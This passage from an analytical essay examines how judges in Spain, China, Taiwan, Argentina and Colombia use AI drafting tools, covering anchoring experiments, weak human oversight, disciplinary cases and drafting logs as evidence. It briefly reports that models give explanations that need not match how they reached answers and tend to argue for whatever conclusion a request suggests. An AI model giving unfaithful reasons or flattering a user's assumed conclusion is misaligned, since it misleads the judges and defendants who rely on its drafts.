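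Asking a model for its reasons is less useful than asking a human assistant. An assistant can tell the judge that the friend's statement sounded honest, or admit to not having read it. A model will also give reasons, but Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that these need not match how it reached its answer. The assistant also has a career to lose, and might refuse to write that the friend lied. A model may object if its designers have trained it to, but most drafting tools are built to supply the text the judge requests.

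Scale matters more than either point. A human assistant who tends to disbelieve late explanations affects only the cases in one judge's office, while a model whose drafts show the same bias affects every court that uses it, and each judge sees only a few of the results. One advantage of this uniformity is that once somebody finds the fault, the developer can correct it everywhere.

The time human assistants took to draft judgments also protected defendants, though nobody intended it, because it limited how many a judge could sign. If each judgment takes an assistant half a day, the judge cannot sign thirty in a morning. A drafting tool removes that limit and leaves only the judge's willingness to read the drafts.

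### Deciding first or reviewing afterwards

A judge can decide before or after the software writes a draft. In Shenzhen and in Taiwan's 2023 design, the judge enters a result and the software writes a judgment to match. Spain lets the judge ask for a draft before deciding and then review it. Some judges elsewhere choose to decide first. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a Texas federal judge, Rodriguez, who sometimes reaches a decision and then has AI draft the ruling in areas of law he knows well.

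Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see AI advice before or after forming their own judgment. They recruited 150 people in Spain, none of them chosen for legal training, to judge three criminal cases from witness statements with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice was right in the first two cases but contradicted the statements in the third. Half the participants rated the defendant's guilt before seeing the advice, and the others saw the advice first.

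When the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the advice. The experiment then showed the wrong advice to the people who had judged first and asked them to confirm or modify it. Only 43.2% of them now gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group on the same step, a gap too small to rule out chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong advice outright. More moved to "medium probability of guilt".

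A second experiment, in which 260 people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice put the probability at 18, and those who saw the advice first put it at 28.

Deciding first therefore protects the judge's decision until someone asks the judge to reconsider it. This is encouraging for systems like Shenzhen's, because software that drafts a judgment for whatever result the judge has chosen does not then produce arguments for the opposite one.

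The same experiment contains the best argument against deciding first. When the advice was right, 63.2% of the people who saw it beforehand got both cases right, against 35.1% of those who judged unaided. If the two cases are independent, that is roughly 80% against 59% per case. Seeing the advice first therefore gained about 20 points when it was right and cost about 29 when it was wrong. The two effects balance when:

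20 × p = 29 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.59

Here p is the share of cases in which the advice is right. When p is above about 59%, people who see the advice first give more correct answers in total than people who decide first. This is a rough estimate from lay people judging very short cases, but a good current model would surely be right more often than that on ordinary drink-driving files. The argument that judges should decide first because they make fewer mistakes that way may soon be wrong.

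There are better reasons for the order. A model that is right in 95 cases out of 100 is most likely to be wrong in the unusual ones, and the law gives the driver with the brandy bottle a judge so that somebody considers that case individually. Criminal courts also treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. The court must acquit if the brandy story might be true, so a draft conviction that moves the judge from "possible" to "unlikely" does more harm than a draft that causes the opposite mistake. And Spain, China and Taiwan all reserve the decision for a judge, even if a model would be more accurate.

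A judge could keep some of the benefit of advice by deciding first, recording the decision, and only then asking the tool for the strongest case against it. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who gave a judgment both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw the estimate first or not at all. Some judges will still give way to a bad argument, as the Spanish participants did, but the record will show that they changed their minds.

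Deciding before seeing a draft also has a weakness. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, a post on a judge's blog, Schlegel warns that when a request suggests a conclusion, an AI tool tends to build an argument for it. Schlegel also warns judges against turning to AI before they have read the record and heard the arguments. Both warnings apply to a judge who clicks "guilty" on a first impression. The click is a decision of a sort, but it gives no reasons to compare with those in the draft.

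The evidence favours deciding before asking for a draft, if the judge writes down the main reasons as well as the result. In the brandy case, the judge could write, "Acquit. Drinking only at home is possible. The bill does not show who drank the wine, and the friend was a believable witness." If the judge can't write that much, it is too early to ask for a draft. With the note written, a judge whose draft rests the acquittal on a fault in the breath test can see at once that the reasons are wrong even though the verdict is right.

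A decision based on an AI summary is already partly the machine's, so what the judge reads beforehand also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of help for 206 law students working through legal complaints. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Newer models write better summaries, but highlighting keeps the judge reading the original document, including words like "only" that a summary can drop.

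### Ben Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require a person to supervise a government algorithm and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the human in charge, and that person takes the blame for failures instead of whoever chose the tool.

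Later evidence supports the point about legitimacy. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation removed the difference, though only part of it among Black liberal participants. The review had this effect even when the human hardly looked at the case, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

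The experiment measured public opinion, not the quality of the decisions. Its results still mean that courts cannot treat public acceptance as a sign that review is working, because a two-minute review reassures most people about as well as a thorough one.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to examine both. Spain, China and Taiwan each require the judge to decide, but none of them requires a court to show how well judges catch errors in drafts.

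One reply is that Green's pessimism reflects bad software. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier findings that free-form explanations can make people accept more wrong recommendations, while explanations that lead them to checkable evidence can make them accept fewer. They built their own assistant on that principle, and its users became more accurate. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with a tool that attaches each AI comment to a particular passage. Writers using the second tool pasted in less text, changed less of the document and felt more in control, and their revisions were about as good. This is weaker support, because writers can feel in control and still miss errors. Better interfaces clearly help with facts that have a source, but they help less with judging whether the friend was truthful.

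Another reply is to make judges give reasons when they accept the machine's proposal, not only when they depart from it, as with a deviation warning. Such reasons can become formulaic, and a model can write them. Even honest reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision. According to a study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, US federal courts list up to thirteen factors when they decide whether a trademark confuses consumers, but only two seem to affect the result. Reasons are most informative if the judge writes them before the draft exists.

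The most promising reply is to check a sample of the judges' work. The Los Angeles study began with such an audit, in which three law students independently examined each of 188 closed cases. It revealed errors that the court had been approving for some time. At 14 minutes per review, the audit took about 130 hours of work, which a court could manage every year.

An auditor who sees only finished judgments cannot tell whether the quality of a good one came from the judge or the tool. The edit history in the Judicial Reform Foundation's proposal is useful because the auditor also needs the original draft. With the drafts, the judgments and the case files, an auditor can count the serious errors in the drafts and the share that judges corrected.

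If errors are rare, however, the sample has to be large. If 2% of drafts contained a serious error, a sample of 500 would include about ten such drafts, and if judges had corrected six of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A court would get a usable figure sooner by putting known errors into drafts for closed cases and asking judges to review them as an exercise. Judges who know they are being tested will check more carefully than they do under an ordinary workload, so that figure would be an upper limit.

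## What happens when the rules are broken, and what the parties are told

Sampling closed cases can show a court how often its judges miss errors, but it does not help a defendant whose judge signed a draft without reading it. The defendant has to find out what happened, then persuade a disciplinary body or an appeal court to act. In the best-known Spanish case, the problem came to light because the judge was careless.

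### The Spanish judge who used ChatGPT

By late April 2026 the CGPJ had fined a provincial court judge €1,000 for using ChatGPT on a judgment. The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), which draws on the newspaper El Español, reports that the judge fed the case file into the chatbot, asked it questions and used the answers in a draft. The judge then presented the draft to the other judges on the panel as the judge's own legal analysis. The case came to light because the judge forgot to delete the questions and ChatGPT's replies from the final text.

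Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official who brings disciplinary charges against Spanish judges, argued that the judge had produced only the appearance of a reasoned judgment and had evaded the duty to judge. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he proposed a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine. These probably correspond to two charges, because Spanish law reserves suspension for very serious faults, in this case inexcusable ignorance of judicial duties, and €501 is the lowest fine for a serious fault. The public prosecutor's office saw no disciplinary fault and wanted the case closed.

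A majority of the CGPJ's Disciplinary Commission chose a middle course. It applied Article 418.8 of the *Organic Law on the Judiciary*, which makes it a serious fault for a judge to reveal, outside official channels, facts or data learned through the job. It rejected the suspension because the judge had used ChatGPT "as aid and complement" and had not let it replace the judicial function.

Press reports leave some doubt about whether there was one such case or two. The radio broadcaster ZOL FM reported the fine, and OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded it on 27 April. Yet on 16 May apd.cat described the decision as still pending. Its story is almost certainly a late account of the same proceedings, because it has the same forgotten questions, proposed penalties and request from the prosecutor's office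 to close the case.

The judge was fined for putting case data into ChatGPT. Article 418.8 does not mention AI, and it would apply equally to a judge who emailed the file to a friend. If the judge had used an official tool just as carelessly, this charge would have failed because no data would have left the official channels.

The finding that ChatGPT only supported the judge is plausible for the outcome, since a judge can decide a case, have software write it up and forget to tidy the text. But anyone who had read the final version in full would have noticed a chatbot's replies in it, so the judge clearly did not give the text the "complete" review that the CGPJ's instruction now requires. An inquiry limited to whether the tool supported or replaced the judge can miss that failure.

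The penalty was near the bottom of the scale, since the law allows fines of up to €6,000 for serious faults. In 2020 the same commission suspended a judge for a month for neglecting judicial duties, according to a ruling published in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2026). That judge's court had a very large backlog and dozens of decisions still to write. A judge under pressure to avoid suspension has some reason to risk a fine like this one.

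### Who can sanction a judge

In Spain, Clause 11 of the instruction from the Consejo General del Poder Judicial (CGPJ) states that breaches may lead to liability under the Organic Law, and it allows preventive or corrective measures within the judiciary. It does not create a new disciplinary fault, so any disciplinary charge must fall under an existing one.

That could be difficult when a judge signs an unread draft from an official tool. One very serious fault is a complete and manifest lack of reasoning, but a language model nearly always supplies reasons. Inexcusable ignorance is a possible charge, although the commission has just declined to apply it to a judge who left a chatbot's replies in a judgment. Spain therefore has a clear penalty for leaking a file, but it is much less certain that a judge would be penalised for failing to read a draft.

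A judge who doesn't use AI can still rely on unchecked AI text. Economist & Jurist mentions a lawyer's complaint against a judge who allegedly relied on AI-invented rulings cited by the prosecution. If the complaint is accurate, looking up the citations would have helped, but a rule about the judge's own drafting tool would not have.

China's *Judges Law* makes leaking trial secrets or private information a disciplinary fault, so a judge who pasted a case file into a commercial chatbot could face a charge much like the Spanish one. For errors in judging, a disciplinary committee at the SPC or in the province gives an opinion on whether the judge acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and the court then decides the penalty. Gross negligence counts only if it produced a wrong result with serious consequences. Judges are responsible for their cases for life, but a judge who signed drafts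 without reading them would not have committed this fault if the drafts were correct.

Taiwan gives the parties a larger role. Under its *Judges Act*, a party can ask the Judicial Evaluation Committee to examine a judge's conduct in a case, and the Disciplinary Court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to removal. A judge's opinion on the law is not a ground for evaluation, so a complaint would have a better chance if it alleged that the judge had not done the work personally. The Judicial Yuan's guidelines could support such a complaint by showing what judges are expected to do themselves.

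### Whether the judgment stands

The CGPJ can fine or suspend the judge who signed a judgment, but the judgment stays in force unless a court annuls it. The El Derecho forum notes that Spain has no express procedural rule on how improper use of AI affects a judgment's validity. One contributor, Rafael Villafáñez Gallego, finds that the first decisions on false or inaccurate AI content have mostly imposed sanctions.

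*Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) analyses an Argentine case in which a judge in the province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery in June 2025. The written judgment contained a chatbot's message that the new version of point IV was "ready to copy and paste". In October the criminal appeal chamber in Esquel annulled both the judgment and the trial, although the defence had not raised the issue, and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

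The chamber reasoned that a judge who delegates the decision violates the defendant's right to have the case decided by the judge the law designates. It added that the judge had kept no record of the tool or the instructions given to it, so nobody could trace the reasoning. The chamber treated the judgment as if it contained no reasons.

In March 2026 the province's highest court reversed the annulment and sent the case back for a decision on the original grounds of appeal. It held that courts review a judgment's stated reasons, not the private process that led to them. Using a tool does not prove that the tool replaced the judge's deliberation, even if there is no way to reconstruct how the judge wrote the text. Annulment requires a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or some concrete harm. The court still insisted that human control must be real, critical and exercised before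 the decision, but a failure of control does not automatically invalidate the judgment.

Under the second ruling, a clumsy sentence in a sound judgment does not lead to a retrial. A retrial is a serious burden, especially for victims and for a defendant in custody. But the approach works least well against well-written reasons, which language models are good at producing. If the court looks only at the stated reasons, a judge who never read them can defend the judgment by pointing to their quality. The defendant has to find an error in the text, and a polished draft may hide the most important error by leaving something out.

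A Spanish court could follow either approach. Spanish law makes a procedural act void if the court ignored essential rules of procedure and this may have left a party unable to defend itself. If the driver with the brandy bottle learned that the judge had signed a draft conviction without reading it, the driver could argue that article 57's validation requirement is an essential rule and that signing an unread draft is not validation. The prosecution would reply that the statute requires only validation and a signature, while the duty of personal, complete and critical review comes from an instruction to judges. The better reading is that validation must involve some actual review, because otherwise article 57 would add nothing to the ordinary requirement of a signature. Even on that reading, the driver would have to show that the breach affected the defence.

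An ordinary appeal is simpler. If the judgment ignores the friend's statement, the driver can attack that gap without proving anything about AI.

The same is true in China, where the second-instance court reviews the facts and the law in full, even beyond the points the defendant raises. It must order a retrial if the trial body was unlawfully composed, or if other procedural breaches may have affected the fairness of the trial. A defendant could argue that software had in effect become a member of the trial body, but that would be hard to win when the judgment names authorised judges. Challenging the finding about the dinner wine would have a better chance.

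Taiwan offers the driver the most useful remedy, because its second-instance court examines the appealed part of a criminal case afresh. The driver can get new judges to consider the brandy story without having to show what the first judge did. At third instance, a judgment is unlawful if a judge who did not take part in the hearing took part in the decision. That provision refers to judges, so it is hard to apply to a drafting tool, even though the tool attended no hearing. An ordinary drink-driving case would seldom reach third instance, since cases involving offences with a maximum sentence of three years normally end at second instance.

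A fresh examination helps only if the appeal judges review the case independently. If they begin with a summary from the same software, and it again drops the word "only", they may repeat the first court's mistake.

### What the parties are told

A party who does not know about a draft cannot challenge how the judge used it. Of the four sets of rules below, Spain's instruction and China's Opinions require traceable records but no notice to the people in the case:

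| Rules | Record of AI use | Notice to the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's instruction | Systems must keep operations traceable | No duty |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic logs, which users must keep for at least six months | The body using the system must inform people when it helps make decisions about them |
| China's 2022 Opinions | The process and results must be traceable | No duty to tell the parties in a case |
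| Taiwan's guidelines, as reported | The published summary mentions no logging rule | The published summary mentions no duty |

The biggest change for Spain would come in December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. Because the duty covers systems that only assist, human review before signature does not remove it. The duty would not apply if the supplier shows that the tool is not high-risk.

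Article 86 goes further and gives some people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects. A court might tell the driver that its decision rests on the judge's own review and not on the output. The driver would then need evidence of the tool's influence to get an explanation of it. Notice under Article 26(11) avoids this problem, though it may be only a standard sentence at the end of the judgment.

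China has already imposed a duty to disclose AI use, but on the parties rather than on judges. The lawyer Sarah Zhao describes the SPC opinions of 7 September 2026 in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Parties who use AI to prepare court filings or reports on similar cases must disclose it and check that the laws, judicial interpretations and cases they cite are real and accurate. They remain responsible for what they submit. Using AI to fabricate evidence or bring a false lawsuit can lead to fines, detention or prosecution.

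As a result, the driver's lawyer must tell a Shenzhen judge that AI helped with the defence brief, but the 2022 Opinions do not require the judge to tell the lawyer that AI wrote the reasons for rejecting it. There is some reason to treat them differently. A lawyer argues for one side and may be tempted to leave in a convenient false citation, so disclosure gives the judge reason to check the brief more closely. A judge has official duties and, in Shenzhen, a system that retrieves statutes from official databases.

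But litigants must disclose their use of AI mainly because its errors can be hard to see, and that is equally true when a judge uses it to draft a judgment. The opposing party and the judge can check a brief before an error in it does any harm, whereas an error in a judgment takes effect unless somebody appeals, and the losing party may have only days to decide whether to do so. Disclosure should help a lawyer check a judgment if it helps a judge check a brief.

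The strongest objection is practical. When a system handles hundreds of thousands of cases, a notice will appear in nearly all of them and readers will ignore it. Losing parties may also treat it as a ground of appeal. If AI assisted in 600,000 cases, one extra appeal per hundred cases would add 6,000 appeals, many of them hopeless. Courts could reduce this risk by making clear that lawful use of AI does not invalidate a judgment, as the Chubut court held.

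They could also make the notice more informative. Portugal's judicial council recommends that judges expressly declare AI use in their written judgments, according to The Portugal Post, but a declaration alone would not tell the driver much. It would be more useful to tell the driver that "the judge requested a draft after the hearing and after deciding to convict, and the tool had the indictment but not the hearing transcript". The defence would then know that the draft could not have taken the friend's testimony into account.

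A Colombian judge went further in a case about a child with autism whose family wanted exemption from charges for therapy. The judge ruled for the child and included the questions put to ChatGPT, and its answers, in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and upheld this use after the judge explained that the decision had come before the questions. The published exchange let the parties check the chatbot's account of the law, but it could not confirm that the judge had decided first. The court had only the judge's word for that, and any judge in that position has an obvious reason to say the same.

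### Proving that a judge did not read the draft

Without access to records, an appellant has to look for evidence in the judgment itself. The clearest sign of AI drafting is a chatbot reply left in the text, but Giammalva Bonfigli points out that looking for such traces identifies careless judges and misses those who delegate just as much but delete them.

Invented citations are better evidence, because a judge who had looked them up would have removed them. A fact that appears nowhere in the file, such as the neighbour smelling alcohol, is also better evidence. If the same odd sentence about "an attempt to shift the time of drinking" appears in forty judgments with different facts, readers may reasonably suspect that nobody adapted it. But judges also reuse their own stock phrases, so repetition does not prove that a judge used software.

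All three systems permit at least some AI assistance, so the appellant has to show that the judge did not review the draft. Even perfect software for detecting AI writing could not prove this, because the style of the prose does not show whether the judge reviewed it.

A log could. Suppose the court's system kept this record in the brandy case, with invented times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:02 | The judge opens the case file and views the indictment. |
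| 16:05 | The judge requests a draft conviction. |
| 16:06 | The system delivers a draft of 2,400 words. |
| 16:09 | The judge corrects the date of the hearing. |
| 16:10 | The judge signs. |

Reading the draft once at 240 words a minute takes ten minutes, but the judge had it on screen for only four. Unless the judge read a printed copy or signed the wrong version, this is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the whole text. The log also shows that the judge asked for a conviction before seeing the draft, so the judge may have decided the outcome alone. The log doesn't record what the judge thought during the trial, and it would be unfair to infer from it that the judge ignored the friend, who had testified in the same courtroom.

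Time records are better evidence that a judge could not have reviewed a draft than that the judge did review it. If a draft stayed open for an hour, the judge might have been checking every time stated in it against the police report, or might have been away from the desk. The number of edits is also ambiguous, because a careful judge may sign a good draft unchanged and a lazy one who knows about the log can replace a few adjectives.

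How much weight a suspicious log deserves also depends on how common unread signatures are. Suppose that judges sign 20% of drafts unread, that 90% of those signatures leave a very short log, and that 10% of the properly reviewed drafts do too, mostly because the judge worked on paper. Then:

P(unread | short log) = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.69

A serious error in the final text strengthens the case. If reviewing judges catch 60% of such errors, 40% survive a real review, compared with all of them when nobody reads the draft. If the error and the short log are independent signs, together they raise the probability to about 0.85. The percentages are invented, but they show why an appellant should look for both.

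To make that combination possible, the court has to keep the original draft and each later version, as well as the times. The versions show where an error came from. If both the draft and the signed judgment omit the friend's statement, the omission began with the tool. If the draft included it and the judge deleted it, the judge made a choice and should be able to defend it. Versions would also help conscientious judges, because a draft with the judge's corrections throughout is the best answer to an accusation of signing blindly.

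Giammalva Bonfigli would require courts to record the AI tool, the queries and the answers, and to inform the parties. The judge would have to check the AI's content and expressly declare that they adopt the reasoning as their own. This declaration would make the judge responsible if no check took place, though it would not prove that one did. Judges already take on that responsibility by signing the judgment, so the records would add more than the declaration.

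It is harder to settle who may see the drafting logs. Spanish law keeps panel deliberations secret, and a court could argue that a judge's exchanges with a drafting tool belong to the same private process. Chinese courts keep an internal file, closed to the parties, for records such as a panel's discussions, and drafting logs could easily end up there. In Taiwan, once a judgment is final, the *Court Organization Act* lets the parties read, but not copy, the opinions that panel members expressed in deliberation. This is a useful precedent for more openness, because if parties can see how human judges argued about a case, it is hard to justify hiding what a program proposed.

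That access comes too late for an ordinary appeal. A court could instead let the appeal judges inspect the log privately when the appellant points to a concrete sign that a rule was broken, such as an invented fact or evidence the judgment doesn't address. This would protect judges from routine searches through their working notes, and appellants would not have to prove the contents of records they have never seen.

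The SPC's September opinions contain a comparable solution. In copyright cases, according to Zhao, a court may require an AI developer who denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data and how its model works, because the developer controls that evidence. A criminal defendant is in a similar position to the copyright claimant when the court holds the drafting log. The rule does not cover judgments, but its reasoning applies well to them.

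The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would normally give a Spanish defendant enough time to appeal and ask the court to preserve the log. It may be too short for an appeal judge who first notices the problem a year later, or for someone trying to reopen a final conviction after the same error appears in other cases. The required logs cover events relevant to a system's risks and operation, and need not include every version of a draft. To show how a judgment came about, a court would have to keep the drafts for as long as it keeps the case file.
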